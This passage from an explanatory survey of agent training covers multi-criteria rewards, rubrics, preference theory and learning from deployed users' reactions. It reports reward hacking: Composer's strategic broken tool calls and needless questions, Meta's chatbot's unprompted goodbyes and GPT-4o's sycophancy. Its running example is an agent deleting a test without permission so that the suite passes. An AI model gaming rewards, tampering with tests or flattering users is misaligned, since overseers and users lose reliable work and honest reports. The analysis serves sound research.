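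Xu and colleagues also need the comments to be unbiased, meaning that on average the true explanation of the task fits them at least as well as any other. Individual comments can be wrong, but reviewers who never open the changed files and always praise a passing test suite would mislead the agent however many comments they wrote. The agent must also be able to judge whether an explanation is consistent with a comment, which requires understanding the comment.

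For self-distillation, this last requirement is the most important. The model is trained to match its own behaviour after reading the comment, so it learns nothing from a comment it can't use and the wrong thing from one it misreads. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that this is why their smaller and less capable models gained less. Kara and Ersoy chose problems within their model's reach, because on harder ones the critic would just have given the solution.

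Teams can check this before training by showing the model a sample of comments, letting it try the same tasks again, and having someone judge whether the second attempts are better. If they are, the model can learn from them through self-distillation. If they aren't, a stronger model can still turn the comments into labels or rewards, which the agent can learn from without reading the comments.

The agent also needs a way to tell when a comment applies. Suppose a user writes "our dates put the day first", which the agent couldn't have learned from the original task. The model given the comment will write the day first, and training will push the model without the comment to do the same for every customer. A fact like this belongs in the project's notes, where the agent can look it up.

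## Judging by several criteria that depend on the situation

As with the date format, the agent can't judge whether a step was permitted without knowing what this user wants. If a user has said that the old date tests are obsolete and can go, the deletion at step 11 of run A is not a fault. A reward that combines several criteria has to take such facts into account, but the simplest kind of combined reward can't.

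### Why fixed weights fail

Suppose a team scores runs from 0 to 1 on two criteria, with a weight of 0.7 for finishing the task and 0.3 for staying within its scope. Run A makes the test suite pass but deletes a test, so it scores 0.7. In run C, the agent can't find the fault, so it stops and asks whether it may delete the test, and scores 0.3. This ranking is wrong unless the user has already allowed the deletion, in which case the question only wastes their time.

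No other pair of fixed weights would help. If finishing has weight $w$, run A scores $w$ and run C scores $1-w$, so A beats C whenever $w$ is above 0.5, with or without permission. Run B does well on both criteria, so it scores highest with any weights. The weights therefore matter when the agent can't satisfy both criteria, as often happens on hard tasks.

Replacing "stayed within scope" with "did nothing the user hadn't allowed" solves half of the problem. Run A's score rises to 1.0 when the user has allowed the deletion, but without permission, run A still scores higher than run C, by 0.7 to 0.3.

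### Context weights, gates and constraints

The team can let the weights depend on the situation. It can make permission a *gate*, a criterion that sets the reward to zero when a run fails it. Or it can maximise one criterion under a *constraint* that keeps violations of another below a limit.

| Rule | Deletion allowed | Deletion not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | A 0.7, C 0.3 | A 0.7, C 0.3 |
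| Weights that change to 0.2 and 0.8 without permission | A 0.7, C 0.3 | A 0.2, C 0.8 |
| Gate on unauthorised deletion | A 0.7, C 0.3 | A 0, C 0.3 |
| Constraint, at a current price of 2 per violation | A 1, C 0 | A −1, C 0 |

All three repairs give the right ranking here, but they fail in different ways. With context-dependent weights, high scores on other criteria can still outweigh a violation. If the team adds criteria for speed and tidy code, scope gets a smaller share of the total weight, and a fast, tidy run that deletes a test may rank first again. The agent also has to know which situation it is in. With the weights in the table, deleting without asking has a higher expected score than asking whenever the agent thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the user would allow the deletion.

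A gate prevents other merits from making up for a violation only if the violation is detected. If the check catches a share $q$ of unauthorised deletions, deleting scores $0.7(1-q)$ on average, which is more than run C's 0.3 unless $q$ exceeds 57%. A gate also gives the same score to a run that deletes one test and a run that deletes the whole suite. If all eight runs in a GRPO group fail the gate, the group provides no signal about which was least bad.

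With a constraint, the team chooses a limit and training finds the price. If $v$ is the share of runs with a violation and $d$ is the limit, training maximises the average finishing score minus $\lambda v$, and adjusts the price $\lambda$ after each round:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(v-d)\big).$$

If the limit is 1%, 5% of runs delete a test and η is 10, the penalty rises by 0.4. It keeps rising until no more than 1% of runs delete a test. *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2024) used this approach for chatbots, with separate human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The limit applies to the average, so a 1% limit still permits deletions in 100 of 10,000 runs. A constraint therefore suits behaviour that is acceptable in limited amounts, such as interrupting the user, and a gate is better for irreversible damage.

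### Letting people name the criteria

All these rules need a list of criteria. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (June 2026), Torne, Mahajan and colleagues let the people who judge a robot help write that list. A person watches videos of two complete runs side by side and chooses the better one separately for speed, hygiene, and anything else that seems to matter. For example, the robot might pick up toast with its fingers in one run, and use a spatula but drop the toast in the other. Because the person judges each criterion separately, they don't have to weigh hygiene against damage on the spot, as they would to say which run is better overall.

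One vision-language model serves as the reward model for every criterion. It receives images from the run along with a question such as "What is the score for hygiene?", scores each moment, and adds up the scores. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to each criterion separately. Because the criterion is ordinary text, the model can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same thing.

Freeform Preference Learning (FPL) keeps the scores for different criteria separate. The reward model scores every stored run on a set of criteria, and the policy learns to imitate all the runs, good and bad, with the scores included in its instructions. For example, a training instruction might specify toast on a plate with a speed of 0.5 and a hygiene of −2.1, measured in standard deviations from the average. When the robot is in use, a person asks for high scores instead. This is RECAP's advantage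 conditioning with several labels instead of one. The team can then collect new runs and comparisons and train again.

The researchers tested FPL on a robot arm, giving each method 20 attempts at each of four tasks. They mainly compared it with imitation of the original demonstrations, imitation that also used successful practice runs, and the same reward-conditioned training with a single overall preference.

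| Task | Imitation | Imitation with successful practice | Overall preference | FPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 68% | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 15% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 10% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 33% | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 31% | 37% | 34% | 75% |

FPL's average is 38 percentage points above the next best method. The cube task exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the other policies had no score for a particular bowl and chose roughly at random. Without that task, FPL leads by 33 points, 73% to 40%. The number of labels doesn't explain the lead. In these comparisons, people gave the overall-preference method about as many labels as FPL, except for the shorts, where matching the number would have cost too much. When that method instead had the same number of video pairs as FPL, it averaged 33%.

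The simulated results are less clear. In a task where the robot had to put two objects in the right containers in the right order, FPL succeeded 84% of the time and policies trained on overall preferences 79%, a difference within the margin of error. In another task, the robot had to place a nut quickly on the right-hand peg, after demonstrations that were fast or slow for the left peg but only slow for the right. FPL succeeded every time and took 27% less time than imitation, so it had learned to place the nut on the right peg faster than the demonstrations showed. The same policy could also place the nut on the left peg when asked. Policies trained on overall preferences reached either peg in at least 89% of attempts, but slowly, so in this test the separate criteria mainly added speed.

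For the toast task, people wrote their own criteria. They made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of runs and used 41 different labels, which the researchers grouped into six topics. The researchers supplied the criteria for the table-setting and cube tasks. The paper describes the criteria for the shorts both as predefined and as written by the annotators. As the robot got better at folding, people paid less attention to whether each fold happened and more to wrinkles and alignment. FPL was 1.85 times as fast per label, since a person watches each pair once and answers several questions.

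With FPL, users set the trade-off between criteria while the robot is in use. They can ask for more care one day and more speed the next by changing the requested scores, without retraining. But they have to choose the scores themselves, and only for criteria that the policy learned in training. If a coding agent can't find the fault, a request for high scores on both finishing the task and staying within scope doesn't specify which one to give up.

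### From types of error to context

Research on language models started with fixed types of error. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu and colleagues (2023) had people mark irrelevant passages, factual errors and missing information in long answers, and trained a separate reward model for each. By changing the weight given to each reward model, they could train language models that gave, for example, shorter or more complete answers. Each language model was still trained with one set of weights for all questions.

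*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) makes the situation part of the input. Its method splits a judgement into choosing a context and deciding which answer is better in that context. A context can be a sentence or a user profile, such as one in the paper that describes someone who wants direct, practical answers and cares little for creativity or personal anecdotes. The researchers built pairs of answers, each with two reasonable contexts that reverse the preference, just as permission reverses the ranking of runs A and C. Existing preference models performed better with the context than without it but didn't make full use of it. A context-aware model trained on such data did better than GPT-4 on the paper's tests.

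Splitting the judgement in two also helps locate mistakes. If a model ranks run A higher, it may have wrongly classified the deletion as allowed by the user, or it may have correctly classified it as not allowed and still ranked A higher. More examples of good judgement won't correct the first mistake.

### Rubrics written for each task

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to judge a run. It states the criteria that a context leaves implicit. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with 7 to 20 criteria each, and labelled every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the trained model's answers.

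The researchers merged the verdicts in two ways. One was a weighted average. If $c_k$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. The alternative was to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one rating from 1 to 10.

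In the date example, a rubric might have "the suite passes" as essential, "deletes no tests" as a pitfall and "explains the result briefly" as optional. If both runs include the explanation, run A scores 1.3/2.2 = 0.59 and run C scores 1.2/2.2 = 0.55. The rubric contains the right criteria, but run A still wins because the essential criterion outweighs the pitfall. Gunjal and colleagues warn that fixed weights can be brittle, and the single rating gave the best results overall. However, the weighted average lets people see how each criterion affected the score.

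The scores below are for models trained with different rewards and tested on 1,000 held-out questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. All the rubric rewards here used the single rating.

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| A rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| A rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
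| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A model can apparently write a rubric about as well as a physician if it has a good answer to work from. Without that answer, most of the rubric's advantage over a reference answer disappears. The HealthBench scores may slightly overstate the method's benefit, because HealthBench itself uses rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test without this problem, the gain over plain ratings was smaller, at most 7% in relative terms. Using one generic list of criteria for all questions worked less well than writing a separate rubric for each.

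### Rubrics for agents

A rubric for an agent also has to cover the steps the agent takes to reach its answer. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (*Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, 2026) and Loye, Su and colleagues (*RUBAS*, 2026) trained tool-using agents with rubrics of this kind. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) uses criteria from human experts for both instruction following and agent tasks.

| Work | Who writes the rubric | Who scores the run | How the scores combine |
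|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | A large model, from a planned workflow and example runs | A smaller model | Average of two scores, behind a gate |
| Loye and colleagues | GPT-5.1, from templates | Mostly programs, with a model to recognise refusals | Weighted average of four scores, with weights set by type of task |
| *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* | Human experts | GPT-5-mini | One reward from required, bonus and penalty criteria |

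Lyu and colleagues generated about 15,000 tasks in which a simulated user held back details that the agent needed. Each task had forbidden actions, such as rebooting the system during a database repair. A run that took a forbidden action scored zero. Any other run scored the average of the share of subgoals it completed and the share of necessary questions it asked. If run C completed half of its subgoals and asked the one necessary question, it would score (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Run A would score zero for an unauthorised deletion.

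Giving credit for questions fixes a weakness of the simple gate, under which run C scores no better than a run that does nothing. But the rubric should require a question only when the agent can't find the answer itself. If it required one in the date example, run B would score only 0.5, even though it completes every subgoal without asking.

Practice at asking questions seems to have mattered a lot. On simulated customer service for an airline, a telecoms company and a shop, the original 8-billion-parameter model scored 15.0, 8.8 and 32.5, and the trained version scored 34.5, 38.2 and 57.2. When the researchers put all the details in the instructions, leaving the agent nothing to ask, the trained scores were only 22.0, 28.9 and 35.3. They report no comparable test of the gate, so its contribution is unknown.

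Loye and colleagues score safe choice of tools, safe tool inputs, safe replies and helpfulness separately, and weight these scores differently for harmful, sensitive and harmless requests. A critical violation receives a penalty score only in its own dimension. If all four weights are equal, a run with a penalty of −1 in one dimension and +1 in the other three still gets 0.5, whereas the gate used by Lyu and colleagues would give it zero.

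Training cut the average risk score of an 8-billion-parameter model across four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% for a simpler rule-based reward. Its score for calling tools correctly fell from 83.7 to 79.5. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the advantage over the simpler reward was much smaller (24.8% against 26.4%). DPO gave the larger model a risk score of 11.8%, but its tool-calling score fell from 85.3 to 0.2. Judged on safety alone, it would have looked like the best model, even though a model that can't use tools has little opportunity to do harm with them. The researchers knew which requests were harmful because they had generated them. A deployed agent would have to work out the type of request before anyone could apply the right weights.

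Rubrics can also guide credit assignment. *TRCA* (2026) assigns each verdict to the step responsible for it. Part of the reward counts a criterion only the first time a step satisfies it, because repeated credit for easy steps would outweigh the credit for the decisive one. *ARCO* (2026) trains a model to write criteria for each step and updates that model together with the policy.

Judging every criterion for every run takes a lot of computation, but the judge needn't be large. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on verdicts from a 1.7-billion-parameter judge and raised its rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts led to a score of 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long. Judges of any size can make mistakes that a policy learns to exploit. For example,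 a judge may give credit for a criterion that the answer never addresses, which *MetaRubric* (2026) calls vacuous credit.

The merging step can also be improved. A sum can give two runs the same reward even though they satisfy different criteria. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) borrow a method from educational testing that accounts for how well each question separates strong students from weak ones. They estimate quality from the whole pattern of verdicts and give more influence to criteria that distinguish the current runs. This scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO on average. But a criterion can be important without separating runs well, so a ban on deleting tests would probably still need a gate.

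### Is one number enough in principle?

Rubric methods like these still reduce each run, or each step, to one number before the policy learns from it. Luo and colleagues object to this, pointing out that a redundant but correct answer and a compact answer full of typos might both get 0.8. They dispute Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward.

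In *Reward Is Enough*, Silver and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* that an agent which keeps its objectives separate can adapt when priorities change, and that optimising a single number risks unsafe behaviour. The two papers address partly different questions. An agent might well learn every skill it needs from one reward, but its designers might still be unable to write down a reward they'd be happy to see it maximise.

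Abel and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a user accepts dates with either the day or the month first, as long as two files match. The agent formats one file and then the other, without access to its first choice when it makes the second. If both matching combinations get the highest possible total reward, the two mismatched combinations must get it too, because they are made up of the same four rewards. The problem disappears if the situation includes the agent's earlier choice. Likewise, a reward for step 11 of run A can depend on permission only if the reward model's input includes the message in which the user gave or refused it.

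*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2023) gives conditions under which one reward is enough to represent a person's preferences. The preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth axiom about time, which requires that adding the same step before two possible futures scales the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

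Continuity, one of the standard axioms, is easy to violate. It requires that if someone prefers a repair to a question and a question to an unauthorised deletion, some gamble between repair and deletion is as good to them as the question. Someone who would accept no risk of deletion violates this axiom, and no finite rewards can represent their preferences. The gate doesn't solve this problem. If the repair in run B earns 1, the question in run C earns 0.3 and an unauthorised deletion earns 0, a strategy with a 31% chance of a proper repair and a 69% chance of deletion still has a higher expected reward than asking.

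The theory therefore doesn't support fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A single reward can depend on permission, and two of the repairs in the first table produce such a reward. But someone has to settle the trade-offs before the reward can be computed, and separate scores let people see those decisions and change them later.

### When neither run is better

Completeness, another of the axioms, requires people to rank any two runs or call them equally good. A reviewer comparing run A with run C might reasonably refuse to do either. Christiano and colleagues discarded such pairs. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) keeps "incomparable" as a fourth answer, because that answer shows where the criteria conflict.

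Their model has $d$ criteria, and $\delta_k$ is the first run's lead on criterion $k$. The chance of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| The first run is better | $\tfrac12\sum_k\delta_k$ |
| The second run is better | $-\tfrac12\sum_k\delta_k$ |
| They are equally good | $\alpha$ |
| They are incomparable | $\gamma\sqrt d\,\operatorname{std}(\delta)+\beta$ |

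The standard deviation is large when one run leads on some criteria and trails on others. Suppose α is 1, β is 0 and γ is 0.5. If run A leads run C by 4 on finishing and trails by 4 on scope, the model gives "incomparable" a probability of 78%. If run B ties with run A on finishing and leads by 4 on scope, the most likely answer is that B is better, at 51%.

Drago and colleagues prove that the fourth answer, "incomparable", makes learning harder. With two or more criteria, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases has a convex loss, the kind in which every local minimum is also a global one. "Incomparable" has to be likely when run A is much better on finishing and much worse on scope, or the reverse, but unlikely in between, where the runs are equal. The loss for that answer therefore has a hump in the middle. Training can settle on a solution that isn't the best, and the bound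 on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable pairs and doesn't shrink with more data.

They also show that, under their model, the learner can always recover the sum of the criteria from sufficiently varied comparisons. With two criteria, it can also recover each one, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of criteria fit the same answers. A policy that is best for a weighting of the learned criteria is still guaranteed to be a sensible compromise when there are two criteria, and approximately so when there are three. With more than three, the guarantee holds only for nearly equal weights.

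These results concern people who give one answer per pair without saying which criterion they are using. FPL asks about each criterion by name, which removes this ambiguity but requires more questions. Drago and colleagues' demonstration uses a small grid world, so nobody yet knows whether real reviewers use "incomparable" in the way the model requires or choose it when they are tired.

### When people disagree

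Two people can want different weights even in the same situation. Suppose 60% of reviewers prefer run A to run C and 40% prefer C, and all of them know the facts. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled answers gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and a policy that maximises this reward chooses A every time, so the minority has no influence. The same data could come from reviewers who barely care and each choose A 60% of the time. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2024) calls such unrecorded differences hidden context, and trains models to predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range can warn of disagreement.

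Averaging people's weights doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the two groups value the runs as follows:

| | 60% of users | 40% of users | Average | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.1 |
| Run C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.4 |

Run A has the better average, but run C is better for whichever group does worse. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proposes training for the worse-off group. Averaging also requires both groups' values to be on a common scale, which comparisons don't provide. If the second group's values were twice as large, run C would have the better average, 0.88 to 0.68. The data don't determine whether to use the average, the worse-off group or a majority vote, so someone has to choose. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers and found it still unclear how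 to collect and use feedback without bias when preferences and values are highly subjective.

Judging each criterion separately shows what kind of disagreement reviewers have. If two reviewers agree that run A finished and exceeded its permission, but rank A and C differently, they disagree about priorities, and more careful reading won't resolve that. If they disagree about whether the agent had permission, showing them both the user's messages may resolve the disagreement.

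Some disagreements don't need a common answer. One user can get short explanations and another long ones, with each user's preferences as the context. But if two maintainers of the same project disagree about whether to delete a test, the agent can follow only one of them. For shared files, the project has to decide who can give permission, and the agent's rubric can then refer to that person's decision.

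## Learning from the reactions of users in a deployed product

People who use an agent react to its work by keeping or undoing an edit, complaining, rephrasing the request, or closing the window, though most never fill in a rubric or compare two runs. A company with many users can record millions of these reactions from real tasks without paying anyone to label runs. But users are trying to get their own work done, so what they do next isn't always a judgement of the agent.

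### From a reaction to a new release

Learning from users' reactions is a loop. The product records what the agent did and how the user reacted, and a program converts the reactions into rewards. The company uses the rewards to update the model, tests it for regressions and releases it, and the product then records how users react to the new version.

Cursor runs this loop on its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours that starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor then updates the weights, runs the new version through tests that include its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

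Cursor still does most of its training in simulated coding environments. A simulation can copy the user's computer quite closely, but the user is much harder to copy. Even the copy of the computer is imperfect. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy. Suppose users complain that Composer's explanations are too long. Training on those complaints makes the explanations shorter, but if the team goes on reusing the same data, they keep getting shorter, because the old data contain no very short explanations and so no complaints about them. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of over-optimisation as one reason to avoid old data. Their other reason is noise, which is high enough that even fresh reactions have to be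 collected in large batches before training makes progress.

Cursor ran A/B tests of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different groups of users. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures without error bars or sample sizes. If they are relative changes and 10% of requests previously led to a dissatisfied message, the new rate would be about 9.7%. Each group would need more than 70,000 requests for that difference to be twice its standard error. Cursor probably has enough traffic for this, but readers can't confirm it without the sample sizes.

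Cursor's earlier results with Tab, its autocomplete feature, show why the choice of metric matters. Cursor first used this kind of training on Tab, and in September 2025 it reported 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

Cursor's later reports mostly cover training in simulation. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes reinforcement learning in close imitations of the Cursor environment, and Composer 2.5 added hints and many more synthetic tasks. Outside the company, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar loop that trains with PPO on users' decisions to accept or reject an edit.

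### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Cursor's pipeline originally discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail a task, which avoided the penalty for failing. This was one way it raised its reward without improving its work.

Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and training uses these rewards directly. Discarding an example with a broken call has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0, because the example doesn't change the model. On a task that Composer completes 80% of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, which is better than a broken call. On a task that it completes 20% of the time, the average is −0.6, so a broken call is better. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. With a reward of −1, a broken call is worse than any attempt with a chance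 of success.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions were useful, as in run C, where the agent asks before deleting a test. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function, but it hasn't published the new formula.

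Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with, because users who are trying to get something done will complain, so each hack works like a bug report. This is true of faults that users notice, but Composer's edit rate was a figure the company tracked, and no single user would have seen it fall. Users might not object to run A either. If someone sees that the tests pass and never looks at the deleted file, the edit persists, the user doesn't complain, and the run counts as a success on two of Cursor's three metrics.

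### Hearts at Meta

Meta has published more detail about a similar experiment with its chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs because hearts correlated more strongly with whether a new user was still active in the second week.

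A reward model was trained on a million replies to predict which ones had received a heart. Replies with hearts made up 10% of this dataset, a hundred times their natural share, and every reply without a heart counted as a negative example. Most of those replies had probably gone to people who don't use hearts. The reward model still predicted behaviour well in aggregate. Across ten versions of the chatbot that hadn't been trained on hearts, the average score it gave each version's replies to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

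Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but different weights on hearts. Each version received at least a million prompts in the A/B test.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
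| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence intervals run from about 1% to 19% for the smaller increase and from 19% to 37% for the larger. Meta assigned users to versions at random but calculated the intervals as if every prompt were independent. Since one user can send many prompts, the correct intervals are probably wider, and the smaller increase might not be distinguishable from zero. The increases are also small in absolute terms, as 28% means 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies.

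People often use a heart to end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving, for instance in reply to "ok" or gibberish. Both versions of Meta's chatbot trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, because questions seldom earn hearts. Composer had the opposite problem, having learned to ask too many questions because a question couldn't be penalised.

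Meta limited the problem by choosing a lower weight for hearts. Han and colleagues suggest that a better fix might be to optimise hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high, which would prevent a cheerful tone from making up for a useless reply. Their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals, since people rarely reward a refusal. Hearts therefore mostly taught the chatbot a more positive tone, and they increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. (OpenAI's GPT-4o became notoriously sycophantic after an update in 2025, which is a more serious case of optimising for what users like.)

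### A judge that reads every reply

A heart or a kept edit gives the model a numerical reward, but users also write what they want changed. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from both together. It trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, while people use it. The assistant runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a server that hosts the model. Serving, judging and training run separately, so the user never has to wait for an update.

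Everything that follows an action counts as a reaction to it, whether it is a message from the user or the output of a tool. A judge model reads the action and the reaction and extracts two signals:

- *An evaluative signal.* The judge votes +1, 0 or −1, several times if necessary, and the majority becomes the reward.
- *A directive signal.* If the reaction contains a useful correction, the judge condenses it into a hint of one to three sentences. Otherwise it writes no hint.

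If a user writes "You should have read the configuration file first", the judge should vote −1 and write a hint about reading the configuration. "Thanks, looks good" gets +1 and no hint. The system then uses the hint for self-distillation, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do with the user's raw message. One loss combines the two signals for each token $i$:

$$\mathcal L_i=w_{\text{score}}\,\mathcal L_i^{\text{score}}+w_{\text{hint}}\,\mathcal L_i^{\text{hint}},$$

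with both weights set to 1. The score part uses the clipped loss of PPO and GRPO. A user receives only one response to each request, so there is no group of runs to compare it with, and the vote itself serves as the advantage. When the judge finds no correction, the hint part is zero.

Votes and hints make up for each other's weaknesses. Nearly every reaction can be turned into a vote, but a vote applies equally to every word of the response. The minority of reactions that contain a hint show which words to change.

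The judge's instructions also have a weakness when we apply them to run A. The judge is supposed to score an action positively if the tool returns a successful result. The blind edit at step 3 and the deletion at step 11 both run without an error, so both would probably get +1. The user's complaint arrives after the last step, and the system attaches it to that step alone. For a long run, someone would still have to trace the complaint back to the steps that caused it.

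### Choosing a hint and limiting its effect

A bad hint can do harm, because it may make the model favour words that it would hardly ever use by itself. The judge therefore writes three candidate hints, and the system picks the one that fits best with what the model already considers likely. For every position in the response, it lists the $k$ most likely tokens without the hint and the $k$ most likely with it, and counts the tokens on both lists:

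$$O[h,i]=\big|\,\text{top-}k(\text{without hint})_i\cap\text{top-}k(\text{with hint }h)_i\,\big|.$$

It then uses the hint with the highest total overlap over the response. For example, with $k=4$ and each action in run A treated as one token, the most likely actions at step 3 without a hint are to edit the parser, run the tests, search the code and open the configuration file. With the hint "Read the configuration file first", they might be to open the file, search the code, run the tests and list the folder, an overlap of 3. With a vague hint such as "Be more careful with dates", they might be to ask the user, write a new parser, add a comment and run the tests, an overlap of 1. The system would choose the hint about the file.

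The count ignores the order of the tokens, so a hint can move the right action from fourth place to first without lowering its overlap. But a hint that changes nothing has the highest possible overlap, so the rule can't filter out useless hints. To avoid them, the judge should write a hint only when the reaction contains a real correction.

Even with a good hint, the probability of a single token can change enormously. The system limits this with a clip. For each of the model's $k$ most likely tokens $v$, the advantage is

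$$A_v=w_v\cdot\operatorname{clip}\big(\log\pi_{\text{hint}}(v)-\log\pi(v),\,-C,\,C\big),$$

where $w_v$ is the token's share of the probability without the hint, and $C$ was 1 in the tests with OpenClaw. The probabilities from the earlier self-distillation example, where the comment about the configuration file lowered the chance of the blind edit from 0.40 to 0.05, give these values:

| Next action | Share without the hint | Difference in log-probability | After the clip | Advantage |
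|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the date parser | 0.40 | −2.08 | −1 | −0.40 |
| Open the configuration file | 0.10 | +1.79 | +1 | +0.10 |
| Anything else | 0.50 | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.18 |

Without the clip, the edit would have an advantage of −0.83. The clip roughly halves that penalty and leaves small differences unchanged. In a test with tool-using agents, responses kept getting longer during training. By the end, 50% hit the length limit without the clip, and 20% with it.

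The choice of hint mattered about as much as having hints. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the combined method took 12.5 sessions to learn users' preferences when it chose hints by overlap and 16.1 when it chose them at random. Using votes alone took 15.8. The number of tokens also mattered. With a smaller model, the method took 31.0 sessions when it used only the token the model had written, 20.2 with the two most likely tokens and 10.3 with the four most likely. Using more than four made little difference.

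### How many sessions it took

These session counts come from three users simulated by a language model. A student wanted help with homework without bold text, numbered lists or boxed answers. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly ones. None stated these preferences in the first message of a session. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions passed before the AI assistant's first response satisfied the user three times in a row. They compared their method with Mem0 and Cognee, two systems that store what they learn as notes, and averaged the results of five trials with a 4-billion-parameter model.

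| Training | Votes and hints | Votes alone | Hints alone | Mem0 | Cognee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all three users | 10.3 | 14.1 | 29.7 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| Each user separately | 15.0 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

When users shared a model, updating its weights was clearly faster than storing notes. When each user had a separate model, there was no difference on average, but results varied by user. The student needed 19.2 sessions with weight updates and 13.4 with Mem0, while the teaching assistant needed 11.8 and 16.0.

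Wang and colleagues suspect that sharing helped because the three preferences are related. Part of the improvement may simply come from more frequent training, since the system trains after every 16 samples and three people using the assistant at the same time produce samples about three times as fast.

The numbers for memory also look surprisingly high. Mem0 could in principle save "no bold text" after one conversation and apply it in the next. It needed about 14 sessions, which suggests that the small model had trouble writing, finding or following its own notes. A stronger model would probably need fewer.

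Wang and colleagues also trained agents on tasks without users, where the judge scored each step from the tool's output or the next screen. Adding these scores to the outcome reward raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that solved competition mathematics with tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for an agent that operated a graphical interface. The researchers tested the interface agent on its training tasks, so its small gain doesn't show that it would do better on new ones.

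### Polite users and users who cannot see the result

OpenClaw-RL instructs its judge to give +1 when a user says thanks or moves on. Its simulated users never tested this rule, because they kept asking for changes until they were satisfied. Real people often thank an assistant that has failed and then do the job themselves.

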